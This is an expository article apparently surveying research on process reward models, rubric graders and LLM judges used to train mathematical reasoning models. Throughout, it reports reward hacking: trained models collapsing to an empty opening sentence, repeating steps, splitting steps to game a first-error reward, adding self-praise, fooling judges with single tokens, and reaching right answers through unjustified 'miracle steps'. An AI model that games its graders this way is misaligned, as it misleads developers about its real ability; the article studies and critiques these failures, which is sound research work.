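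Some of the gain may come from finishing within the token limit rather than from better reasoning. On the 2025 AIME, the untrained model's responses averaged 7,728 tokens, close to the 8,192-token limit used in training, and the trained model's were about 10% shorter. Wang and colleagues looked for reward hacking by picking the highest-scoring of up to 256 responses and found no sustained drop in accuracy. They acknowledge that a model could still exploit the reward and that their tests can't establish faithfulness.

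Other researchers want models to keep their failed attempts. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) turns failed branches into training examples of how to recover. *Re²* (2026) rewards a model for starting again when that is more likely to succeed. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and a restart earns the estimated chance of success from scratch. If that chance is 60% and the current approach would succeed only 20% of the time, restarting earns 0.6 and continuing earns an average of 0.2. A penalty on failed steps would instead discourage restarting.

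## Process reward models: grading each step, and rewarding fluent errors

The shape of a trace shows where a model changed direction, but not whether its steps are right. Developers train process reward models (PRMs) to judge each step. DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing R1 but abandoned them, partly because models learn to exploit trained graders. Researchers have since measured how severe this exploitation can be, and have tested rewards that use step scores more cautiously.

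### Where the step labels come from

A PRM is usually a language model with an extra output that scores a partial solution. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, give the standard form. For a problem x and the steps s_1 to s_t, the score of step t is

r_t = σ( f(x, s_1, …, s_t) )

Here f is the network's raw output, and σ is a function that converts it to a number between 0 and 1. Each training step has a label y_t, which is 1 if the step is good and 0 if it is bad. Training minimises

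−y_t log r_t − (1 − y_t) log(1 − r_t)

If the grader gives a step a score of 0.9, its loss is 0.11 if the step is good and 2.30 if it is bad, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Some newer graders first write a critique of the step, then answer "yes" or "no" to whether it is correct. The probability of "yes" becomes the score.

The labels originally came from people. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people check the steps of mathematics solutions that a model had written, and released about 800,000 of these labels. They trained one grader on the step labels and another only on whether the final answer was right, then had each grader pick the best of many solutions to the same problem. The step grader's picks were right on 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the other grader. The comparison did not test how well either grader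 would work for training a model to write solutions.

Human labels are expensive, so developers looked for automatic ones. One method is to cut a solution off after a given step, have a model complete it several times, and count how many completions reach the right answer. If six of eight do, the step gets a label of 0.75. OmegaPRM, a version of this method, saves computation by using binary search to find the first error. If completions from the halfway point succeed, the first error probably comes later, so the search moves to the second half.

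These labels measure whether a step helps the model reach the right answer, not whether the step is correct, so the false 5,000 mg maximum in the paracetamol example would score well. A correct step can also get a low label if the rest of the problem is too hard for the model.

Another method is to have a capable language model read the solution and mark each step. This is cheaper than paying people, but a grader trained on those marks also learns the model's mistakes. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which appears in most of the experiments below, was trained only on examples where the completion method and a judging model agreed. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues also describe labels from formal proof tools, and a system that uses human labels only when the automatic ones are uncertain.

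### Turning step scores into one grade

To rank solutions or train a model, a developer often has to combine the step scores into one number. Suppose a grader gives the four steps of a solution 0.95, 0.30, 0.85 and 0.90. The grade then depends heavily on the rule, and so does the effect of adding four more steps that each score 0.95:

| Rule | Grade | Grade with four added steps |
|---|---|---|
| Last score | 0.90 | 0.95 |
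| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Product | 0.22 | 0.18 |

The right rule depends on what the scores mean. Some graders estimate, from the steps so far, the chance that the solution will end in a right answer. For these, the last score uses the most information, and the 0.30 may only mean that the solution looked doubtful before it recovered. Other graders estimate whether a particular step is correct. For these, the minimum makes more sense, because one bad step can invalidate a derivation.

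The mean has an obvious weakness, which Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, express in a formula. If a solution has k steps with a mean score of r, and someone adds m steps with a mean score of u, the grade changes by

m/(k + m) × (u − r)

In the example, this is 4/8 × (0.95 − 0.75), or 0.10. Adding steps cannot raise the minimum, because the lowest score is still included.

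Shihab and Afrin tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They took correct solutions to grade-school problems, changed the answers to wrong ones and padded the text with plausible checking steps. A search program looked for the edits that raised the grade most. When the grade was the mean of the step scores, the search found 44 padded solutions that scored higher than the correct originals, by as much as 0.294. It found only one when the grade was the minimum step score. After the grader was fine-tuned on successful attacks, a repeat of the search found 1 instead of 44, so developers can repair a known weakness. Using the minimum isn't a complete defence, since a model could also rewrite the low-scoring step so that it sounds better.

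### Finding the first error

The usual test of a step grader is ProcessBench, a collection of mathematics solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step, if there is one. The grader has to find that step or report that the solution has no errors. If a is its accuracy on solutions with an error and b is its accuracy on solutions without one, its score is

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A grader that never reports an error has b = 1 but a = 0, so it scores 0.

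A grader that scores each step also needs a cut-off. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, tried several on ProcessBench and found that 0.8 worked best for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. With that cut-off, the grader would flag an error at the second step of the example above. Liu and colleagues consider current graders accurate enough at this task to base training rewards on it.

They also point out that most training methods use the scores differently from ProcessBench, which tests only whether the scores fall below the cut-off at the right step. A developer who adds up step scores relies on their exact size, which can rarely be checked against a correct value. ProcessBench's solutions are also fixed, whereas a model in training adapts to the grader.

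### What moves the scores

In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, tested both situations. They first altered ProcessBench solutions and measured how the grades changed, then trained a model on the grades. They studied Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, using the lowest step score as the solution's grade, and two sizes of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, using the last step score.

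GPT-4o made eight kinds of change to the solutions or the questions. Four of them, such as rewording, should not affect the grade. The others include inserting an unjustified assumption and pairing the solution with an unrelated question. GPT-4o also checked that each change was of the intended kind, and the researchers looked at the cases where the grade moved by more than 0.5. Their summary table gives these average changes for the two 7-billion-parameter graders:

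| Change | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Solution made more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Statements reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unjustified assumption inserted | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question swapped for another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

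Harmless changes barely affected the grades, so neither grader simply gives longer solutions higher grades. The graders were much less consistent about changes that damaged the solution. Skywork took off only 0.15 on average for an unjustified assumption. Qwen did better, taking off 0.78 on average, but the researchers report that some damaged solutions lost the whole grade while many others lost almost nothing.

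The paper's text and table conflict on swapped questions. According to the text, Skywork reliably penalises them, with changes clustered around −0.8, while Qwen mostly fails to detect them. In the table, Qwen has the larger average drop. The two accounts of Skywork can't both be right, because with the table's mean of −0.20 and standard deviation of 0.25, at most 15% of its changes could be −0.8 or lower, whatever the shape of the distribution. It is therefore unclear which grader is better at detecting a solution to the wrong problem, though neither account shows both doing it well.

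An earlier study examined the role of the question more closely. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed the question, swapped it or changed its numbers, and found that removing it affected the scores least. They also had graders choose the best of several solutions under these conditions. The table gives the average accuracy on four mathematics tests:

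| Grader | No grader (%) | Normal input (%) | Question removed (%) | Question swapped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B step grader, best of 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Both graders still provided roughly four fifths of their usual benefit when the question was removed from their input. Xu and colleagues conclude that graders check whether a solution is consistent and hardly need to understand the problem.

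The swapped questions complicate this conclusion. When shown the wrong question, the Llama grader chose worse solutions than were chosen without a grader, so it must have been comparing the solution with the question. A good solution also repeats most of the question's numbers, so a grader can still check a lot without the question. But it can't detect a consistent solution to a different problem. If the question said that a person takes two tablets three times a day, a trace that worked out the dose for four times a day would look fine to a grader that hadn't seen the question.

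### Training on step scores alone

Tiwari and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the 2024 AIME problems. They used GRPO, the method from DeepSeek-R1, with the step grader's score as the only reward. No program checked the answers during training, although the researchers tracked accuracy separately.

With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork grader, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8 as the model learned to write elaborate but incorrect mathematics. Accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%.

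With the Qwen grader, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model gave every problem the same response: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Nothing in that sentence is false, so a grader that looks for errors finds none. The minimum rule makes this worse because adding steps can't raise the minimum. Once the opening sentence has a nearly perfect score, attempting the problem can only lower the grade, so the rule protects against padding but also encourages a model to write as little as possible.

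The researchers also showed that someone with access to a grader's internal calculations can compute text that raises the scores of flawed solutions, though this worked far better on the smallest of the three graders.

### How much of the reward was style

To find out what the Skywork grader had been rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues gave the trained model the 2025 AIME, which it had not trained on. They then reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics and graded them again. The average grade was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training, and 0.472 when the trained model's solutions were reworded.

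total gain = 0.641 − 0.246 = 0.395

loss from rewording = 0.641 − 0.472 = 0.169

share of the gain due to style = 0.169 / 0.395 = 0.43

So 43% of the improvement disappeared when the wording changed. The researchers attribute the other 57% to content, but that content wasn't necessarily correct. Rewording preserves the number of steps, the choice of formulas and every false claim, and the model still got nearly all its answers wrong. The share of the gain that came from exploiting the grader is therefore probably well above 43%.

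Rewording lowered the grades of ordinary solutions by only 0.02. Training explains much of the difference, because it reinforces wording that the grader overrates, and rewording removes that advantage. Nobody had selected the ordinary solutions for their grades, so those grades were little inflated to begin with. A developer could watch for this problem by rewording a sample of outputs during training and checking whether the gap between the original and reworded grades grows.

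The comparison also has a weakness, because the researchers used the 7-billion-parameter Skywork grader for the ordinary solutions and the 1.5-billion-parameter one for the trained model's. The smaller grader may be more sensitive to wording in general. The researchers could have settled this by rewording the untrained model's solutions and grading them with the smaller grader.

Several features of the training experiment made failure likely. The model was tiny and the problems were among the hardest that developers commonly use, so it produced almost no correct solutions for the reward to reinforce. An outcome reward would have given no credit for the empty opening sentence. The results therefore show what can happen when a step grader is the only reward and the task is too hard for the model, and they may not apply to other uses of step scores.

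Size and difficulty aren't the whole explanation, though. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger model that specialises in mathematics, on a broad set of 57,000 questions, using an ordinary step grader and no answer checks. The reward again rose quickly while accuracy fell. This time the model wrote very long, almost entirely repetitive responses. A grader that judges steps one at a time can give a correct step a good score every time it is repeated.

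### Long reasoning traces

Most step graders were trained on short, tidy solutions, but reasoning models write long traces full of guesses and revisions. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-Math-PRM can guide such models. At each step, a model wrote five continuations and the grader chose one to keep, with no training involved.

The method helped all four ordinary mathematics models on all three tests. DeepSeekMath-7B, for example, went from 36% to 48% on MATH500. For the three reasoning models, accuracy fell in eight of nine comparisons. The exception was a Llama model distilled from R1, which rose from 24% to 41.5% on OlympiadBench, despite the paper's claim that the grader consistently failed to help reasoning models.

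Most of the declines were small. The model gpt-oss-20b went from 72% to 70% on MATH500, which is within the margin of error for a test of 500 problems. The reasoning models' starting scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B scored 74% on MATH500 with its thinking mode on, whereas Liu and colleagues measured 82.5% for the smaller Qwen3-4B with thinking off. A length limit or another part of the set-up may have lowered the reasoning models' scores. The experiment is good evidence that this grader rarely helps reasoning models, but weaker evidence that it harms them.

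Dontsov and colleagues blame formatting, based on the grader's internal activity. They used a linear formula to try to predict the grader's scores from the activity in each of its 28 layers. For ordinary solutions, the predictions were poor in the early layers and became good only in the second half of the network. For reasoning traces, they were already fairly good at the second layer, before a network has usually done much analysis of meaning. The researchers also found 50 internal features that respond mainly to reasoning traces, 40 of which react to things like spacing, punctuation and special characters rather than mathematics.

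This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. They chose the 50 features for distinguishing reasoning traces from other solutions, and formatting is one of the clearest differences between the two. To show that formatting affects the scores, they would have to switch off those features or reformat the traces, then grade the traces again. A step grader trained on clean solutions could also misgrade long traces because its training data contains few harmless wrong guesses, like the whole-number guesses in the rectangle problem.

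### Tying step scores to the outcome

Zhang and colleagues think ordinary step graders are easy to exploit because their scores have no fixed relation to the final answer. Their grader estimates h(t), the probability that the solution first goes wrong at step t, given that it was on track until then. The probability that a solution with T steps never goes wrong is then

S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

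They train the grader to make S(T) high when the answer is right and low when it is wrong. For wrong answers, it also learns to identify the step where the solution went wrong. In reinforcement learning, each step earns

r_t = log(1 − h(t))

The rewards for all the steps add up to log S(T), so a model can increase its total only by writing a solution that the grader rates as more likely to be right. If the four scores in the earlier example were values of 1 − h(t), S(T) would be 0.22, the product in the table. Repeating steps no longer raises the total, because no step can have a reward above zero.

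| Reward for Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step grader | 71.6 | 10.0 |
| Conditional step grader | 77.8 | 43.3 |
| Conditional step grader and answer check | 80.4 | 33.3 |

The conditional grader avoided the collapse into repetition and did much better than the ordinary one. Adding an answer check appeared to hurt performance on AIME, but the difference was three problems, so it may be noise.

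The formula can still give a high score to a response that consists only of an empty opening sentence. Such a response has one step, and if the grader finds no error in it, S(T) will be close to 1. To score it low, the grader must have learned that a response without an answer counts as wrong, but a training set of complete solutions may contain few such examples.

A different way to connect step scores with outcomes is to keep checking the answers and limit what the step grader can add. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, describe a problem that asks for the maximum of

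(wx + xy + yz) / (w² + x² + y² + z²)

for positive numbers. The model assumed that all four numbers were equal and got 3/4. The correct maximum is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The solution was orderly and each step sounded plausible, so the step grader gave it 0.736.

Used directly, that score would be a substantial bonus for a wrong answer. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues instead subtract the average score of all the wrong attempts at the same question. Here the average was 0.643, so the bonus shrinks to 0.093. Wrong attempts with below-average scores get a penalty, and right attempts keep their full step scores. The training signal for each attempt is the usual GRPO advantage for the answer plus a multiple of this adjusted score. Their results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with eight attempts per question, show how much the subtraction matters:

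| Reward | MATH500 (%) | OlympiadBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 68.4 | 31.3 |
| Answer and unadjusted step scores | 67.8 | 30.8 |
| Answer and adjusted step scores | 74.9 | 35.1 |

Using unadjusted step scores worked no better than using no step grader. The adjusted scores helped less consistently on a 7-billion-parameter model. Trained with them, the model scored 57.0% on the 2023 AMC, compared with 66.0% for a version trained only on answers.

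Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that the subtraction reduces noise without changing what training aims for on average. That would be true if they subtracted the same amount from every attempt, but they subtract it only from wrong ones. This also increases the advantage of right answers, which may account for part of the improvement. In a separate comparison with four attempts per question, subtracting one average from all attempts gave 63.8% on MATH500, compared with 74.1% for their method.

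The adjustment offers less protection on very hard questions. If every attempt is wrong, the answer check gives them all the same score, so the adjusted step scores alone determine which attempts training reinforces. The most fluent wrong solution then gets the largest bonus. In the Berkeley experiment, the small model's attempts were all wrong on nearly every problem.

### Penalising only from the first error

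Liu and colleagues, at Tencent and the University of Virginia, use the step grader only to find the first error in a response, which is the task that ProcessBench tests. If the answer is right, the whole response gets a value of 1. If it is wrong, they treat the first step that scores below 0.8 as the error. The text before that step gets a value of 0.5, and that step and everything after it get 0. They then subtract the average value of the group's responses from these values.

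Suppose a model makes four attempts. Two are right, one goes wrong after 60% of its text, and one is wrong from the start. The average values of the responses are 1, 1, 0.3 and 0, so the group average is 0.575. The right answers get an advantage of 0.425. In the third attempt, the good opening gets −0.075 and the rest gets −0.575, so training discourages the error much more than the steps before it. For models that have already learned to follow instructions, Liu and colleagues raise the opening's advantage to zero if it is negative.

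When every attempt is wrong, an outcome reward provides no training signal, but this scheme still can. Replacing the two right answers above with attempts that fail immediately lowers the group average to 0.075, so the good opening gets an advantage of 0.425.

Wrong responses often contain useful work. Among 3,000 of them, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, which came about a third of the way through on average. A model was also made to continue from these correct openings on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME. It found the answer at least once on eight problems that it had failed in all 32 of its original attempts. However, the continuations gave it up to 1,024 more attempts per problem, which may explain some of the improvement.

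The first version of the reward led to a new kind of reward hacking. The program recognised steps by the words "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and rewarded everything before the first wrong step. The model learned to split its work into many tiny steps so that more of its text came before the error. Liu and colleagues then stopped rewarding the last part of the text before the error, a stretch as long as the question. This removed much of the benefit of splitting steps, and the number of steps fell substantially.

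They compared the final version with three other rewards, averaging accuracy over eight mathematics tests:

| Reward | Qwen3-4B-Base (%) | Qwen3-8B-Base (%) | Qwen3-4B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 33.7 | 36.6 | 42.9 |
| Answer mixed with the average step score | 31.8 | 35.2 | 39.8 |
| Answer, with partial credit for late errors | 32.4 | 35.0 | 43.1 |
| Answer, with credit for the text before the error | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.8 |

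Mixing in the average step score made all three models worse than training on answers alone, which agrees with the earlier result for unadjusted scores. The partial-credit method also uses the position of the first error, but it applies the same credit to the whole response, including the mistake. Its weaker results suggest that the benefit comes from rewarding the right part of the text. The gains over training on answers alone are modest, at 1.4 to 1.9 points.

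Liu and colleagues tested only models that write numbered steps without a long thinking phase. In a longer trace, the first false statement might be a guess that the model soon rejects, and the method would penalise all the good steps after it. The method also uses the step grader only on traces with wrong answers. The paracetamol trace with the 3,500 mg sum ends in the right answer, so it would get the full reward. To catch that error, a grader has to check traces with right answers too, as whole-solution rubrics do.

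## Rubric rewards for unjustified leaps to the right answer

A rubric lists what a solution should contain and how many points each part earns. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to grade whole solutions, including those with right answers. They mainly targeted miracle steps, which are jumps to a correct result that the preceding work does not support.

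One of their examples comes from a 2024 AIME problem. Each of 900 residents owns between one and four kinds of item, which makes 2,024 items in total. Exactly 437 residents own two kinds and 234 own three. How many own all four? To count each resident once, subtract the extra items:

2,024 − 437 − 2 × 234 − 3x = 900

The correct equation gives x = 73. The model wrote 3,600 instead of 900, solved the wrong equation to get x = −827, and wrote x = 73 in the next step. An outcome reward gives this solution full credit.

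### Right answers with flawed reasoning

To find out how common such solutions are, Mang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on outcome rewards and had it attempt each of 170 competition problems four times. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose categories of flawed reasoning, and four annotators with advanced mathematical training checked the solutions and refined the categories.

| Type | Example | Count |
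|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without ruling out x = 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then claims the rule for all n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Gets −827, then writes 73 | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes that the largest triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true | 18 |
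| Outcome irrelevance | Gets −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

The annotators judged 152 of 403 right answers (38%) flawed. The counts in the table add up to 131, so they don't cover all the flawed answers. The flaws also vary in seriousness. One line would fix a failure to rule out x = 0, whereas a miracle step leaves out the derivation itself.

Larger models from 2025 made the same kinds of error. Mang and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the small model had used flawed reasoning every time it reached the right answer. GPT-5 gave 29 right answers on these problems, 4 of them with flawed reasoning. o4-mini gave 25, 12 of them with flawed reasoning, though it wrote so little that its reasoning was hard to assess. Because the researchers chose problems that had exposed this weakness in the small model, the figures don't show how often it occurs in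 general.

A model can make a miracle step only if it can reach the answer some other way. When the researchers made the small model answer without any working, the right answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the test. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. The right answer was among the model's top 64 for 83% of problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorized some answers during pretraining, but acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational.

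### From a rubric to a reward

Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a ten-point rubric for each training problem without seeing a reference solution. Its instructions are to award points for stating a strategy, for working out and checking the necessary results, and for linking them to the conclusion. Each criterion must describe something visible in the text, so terms such as "rigor" and "clear thinking" are banned. The researchers dropped the problems that Gemini answered wrongly, which left about 9,000 of 10,000.

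Here is an invented rubric for the residents problem, with the points that the solution above would earn:

| Criterion | Points | Earned |
|---|---|---|
| Plans to count each resident once | 1 | 1 |
| Subtracts the extra items of residents who own two, three or four kinds | 3 | 3 |
| Sets the result equal to 900 | 3 | 0 |
| Solves that equation | 2 | 0 |
| States the answer, 73 | 1 | 1 |

Gemini then scores a large set of solutions against their rubrics. Mang and colleagues checked 1,320 of these scores by hand and found 19 wrong. A 4-billion-parameter grader learns to reproduce the scores, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with the reward

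R = 1 − |predicted score − Gemini's score| / 10

If Gemini gave a solution 5 points and the grader predicts 8, the grader earns 0.7.

Finally, the grader scores every attempt the model in training makes, and the model's reward is that score divided by ten. The solution above would earn 0.5. This reward replaces the answer check, so a careful solution with a slip near the end can earn more than a right answer reached by an unjustified leap.

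### What rubric training changed

Mang and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same problems for 200 steps, one with the rubric reward and one with an outcome reward. They compared the two models on Verified Pass@N, with Gemini as the judge. Like Wen and colleagues' CoT-Pass@K, this metric counts a right answer only if the reasoning is sound.

The rubric-trained model did better on all four tests. On the 2024 AIME, with 1,024 attempts per problem, its Verified Pass@N was 62.6%, compared with 26.7% for the model trained on answers. But with so many attempts, the judge, Gemini, has many chances to make a mistake. It accepted 9 of 304 solutions that people had found flawed, or about 3%. If its errors are independent, a problem whose only right answers come from 20 flawed solutions has a 46% chance of counting as solved.

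The human labels, which cover a few attempts per problem, show a smaller gain:

| Reward | Right answers | Sound | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 403 | 251 | 152 (38%) |
| Rubric | 457 | 304 | 153 (33%) |

Rubric training produced 21% more sound solutions but left the number of flawed ones almost unchanged.

The kinds of flaw did change. In a larger sample that Gemini labelled, miracle steps fell 71%, from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer solutions having more room for small slips.

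The count behind the 71% figure leaves out every solution that Gemini gave a perfect rubric score, because Mang and colleagues wanted to study errors that a rubric could correct. If the model had learned to make leaps that earn full marks, they would not appear in the count.

### General judges and specific criteria

A judge can apply the same criteria to every question instead of using a separate rubric for each. *Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) used such a judge to train a 7-billion-parameter model to notice false premises in questions about images. The model earned rewards for its answer and format, plus another if a language model judged its trace coherent, relevant and supportive of its answer. Its overall score for recognizing true and false premises rose from 75.9% to 79.5%. The training also included imitation, and no experiment isolates the judge's effect.

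A general judge could catch the leap from −827 to 73, since the solution contradicts itself. Omissions are harder to catch. In another of Mang and colleagues' problems, two rectangles have the corners D, E, C and F on one line, and a complete solution has to consider the possible orders of these points. All four leading models they tested failed to do so. A solution with this gap can be coherent, but a rubric that gives points for ruling out the other orders would expose the gap. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the four models, so a rubric it wrote might have the same gap.

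Mang and colleagues compared three ways to detect flawed solutions. Their rubric grader had an F1 score of 0.69. A general judge, which received only the list of six flaws, scored 0.55, and a process reward model scored 0.38. The rubric grader had the advantage of training on Gemini's scores, whereas the general judge was an ordinary Qwen3-4B with a prompt. Even among solutions that the rubric grader gave its top score of 10 points, 17.6% were flawed.

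Evidence from computer security also favours specific checks. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), a general judge missed 86.8% of the cases where a structured audit found errors in a model's reasoning about vulnerable code. But a language model judging the reasoning in a structured way reported too many errors at almost every stage, so structure alone doesn't make a judge accurate.

### Unforeseen methods and solutions written for the rubric

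A rubric can give too little credit to a valid method that its writer did not foresee. For example, a solution to the residents problem could use two simultaneous equations, one for residents and one for items, without subtracting extra items. A grader who applied the invented rubric strictly would deduct several points from this solution. Mang and colleagues therefore prompt for criteria that fit any valid method. A grading prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) instructs the grader to treat the marking scheme as advice. Neither instruction guarantees fair marks. Mang and colleagues warn that their grader, which stays fixed during training, may undervalue new kinds of reasoning.

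The opposite failure is to give a solution points it doesn't deserve. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions and had three stronger models check the grader's decisions. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three checkers rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The graders' typical mistakes were giving full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion and crediting claims that an answer only implied.

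A stronger grader doesn't make up for a bad rubric. The checkers compared answers from before and after training with the stronger medical grader. Using the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric points were for including something, and only 9% were for avoiding errors or other faults. A mathematics rubric can penalize a leap by requiring the missing step, but it can't list every false statement a solution might add.

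Models can also exploit a judge's bias toward irrelevant features. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added a bonus of 0.5 for an irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. In six of eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus after 68 to 478 training steps. It tended to learn sooner when the feature already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones. On a health test, the model rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 after training without a bonus and 42.8 before any training.

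Three of the six models began to exploit the bonus only after step 200, where Mang and colleagues' training ended. The experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but longer rubric training might have revealed more gaming. Mang and colleagues considered whether their model had learned to earn points by writing more, but rejected this because longer solutions were less likely to be sound (a correlation of −0.24). The correlation is weak evidence because they didn't control for problem difficulty, as Feng and colleagues did, and it doesn't show whether the grader overrates longer solutions.

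One proposed defence, *Rubric Dropout* (2026), leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so that the rubric varies during training. Another, *RubricArmor* (2026), repairs faults in the rubrics before training begins.

### Judges that accept an opening line

Some judges give credit to responses with no content at all. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave judges a question, the correct answer and a response that consisted only of a punctuation mark, a blank space or an opening such as "Thought process:". The table gives the share of such responses that each judge accepted, averaged over ten responses and five tests:

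| Judge | Accepted (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 |
| o1 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, retrained by Zhao and colleagues | 0.1 |

The researchers found the problem when a model they were training with the Qwen 72B judge began to write little except such openings. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, puts the share of "Thought Process:" responses at 94.26%. To fix the problem, Zhao and colleagues retrained a smaller judge with 20,000 extra examples, each the first sentence of a solution, labeled "no". Hiding the question also helped. On one mathematics test, it reduced the Qwen 72B judge's acceptance rate from 78.7% to 2.8%, probably because the judge could then do little more than compare the response with the correct answer.

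Later results vary by judge and setting. In *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (2026), the trick changed at most 20% of verdicts, and three of five judges never changed theirs. But Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a model found such a weakness on its own during training. In 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems, training collapsed, mostly into empty responses. Retraining the judge on known tricks prevented the collapses, but a new search found other tricks that still worked up to 31% of the time.

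A rubric grader should be harder to fool in this way, because the empty opening sentence that the step grader accepted in the Berkeley experiment contains nothing that earns points on a rubric. But Zhao and colleagues' judges accepted blank responses even when given the correct answer, so a rubric grader needs to be tested on blank responses too.

### The rubric or the knowledge behind it

Rubrics may help because they split a judgment into parts, or because they tell a weak grader how to solve the problem. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had models grade competition proofs with different kinds of help. The table shows the average difference from experts' marks on a scale of 0 to 7:

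| Help for the grader | o3 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 | 1.71 | 2.84 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 1.40 | 2.74 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 1.02 | 1.30 |
| Both | 0.96 | 1.06 | 1.36 |

The marking scheme helped the graders more than the reference solution did, especially R1, and providing the solution as well as the scheme made little difference. But Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from reference solutions, so they already contained much of the same information. The experts also used these schemes to mark the proofs, which favours any grader that has them.

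Reference answers also seem to improve the rubrics themselves. Gupta and Joshi report that a model trained with rubrics written using reference answers scored 35.9 on a health test, compared with 32.0 for a model trained with rubrics written without them.

Mang and colleagues' gain could come from Gemini's own mathematical knowledge, but not from a reference solution, because Gemini wrote the rubrics without one. Gemini had solved every problem that remained in the training set. The sample rubric in its prompt also includes an intermediate result, so the rubrics it wrote may contain parts of a worked solution. The small grader also learned from Gemini's scores.

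To separate these effects, Gemini would have to score solutions without rubrics. It had already scored whole solutions with the rubrics to produce the grader's training data. Scoring the same solutions without the rubrics, and training a second grader on the results, would take about as many requests again. Mang and colleagues say scoring without rubrics would take too many requests, around 200 per problem instead of one, but that estimate assumes a separate request for each of 20 steps in 10 solutions.

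## DeepSeekMath-V2: grading whole proofs and checking the grader

A rubric for a problem like the one about 900 residents can at least include a point for the right number, but a proof problem has no such number to check. If the task is to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n, every attempt ends with "so n² + n is even", which was already in the question. A grader therefore has to judge the whole argument.

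In early 2025, reasoning models were doing impressively on the numerical problems of AIME, but *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) found substantial limitations when it tested 11 of the best on full proofs from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers were also bad at judging proofs, and often accepted ones with obvious logical flaws.

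Later in 2025, a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with proofs in ordinary language, and in October 2026 OpenAI published new results on 372 open research problems. But training a model to write proofs still requires a way to grade them. DeepSeek, which had trained R1 on final answers, published its method for grading proofs in November 2025.

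### Training a verifier

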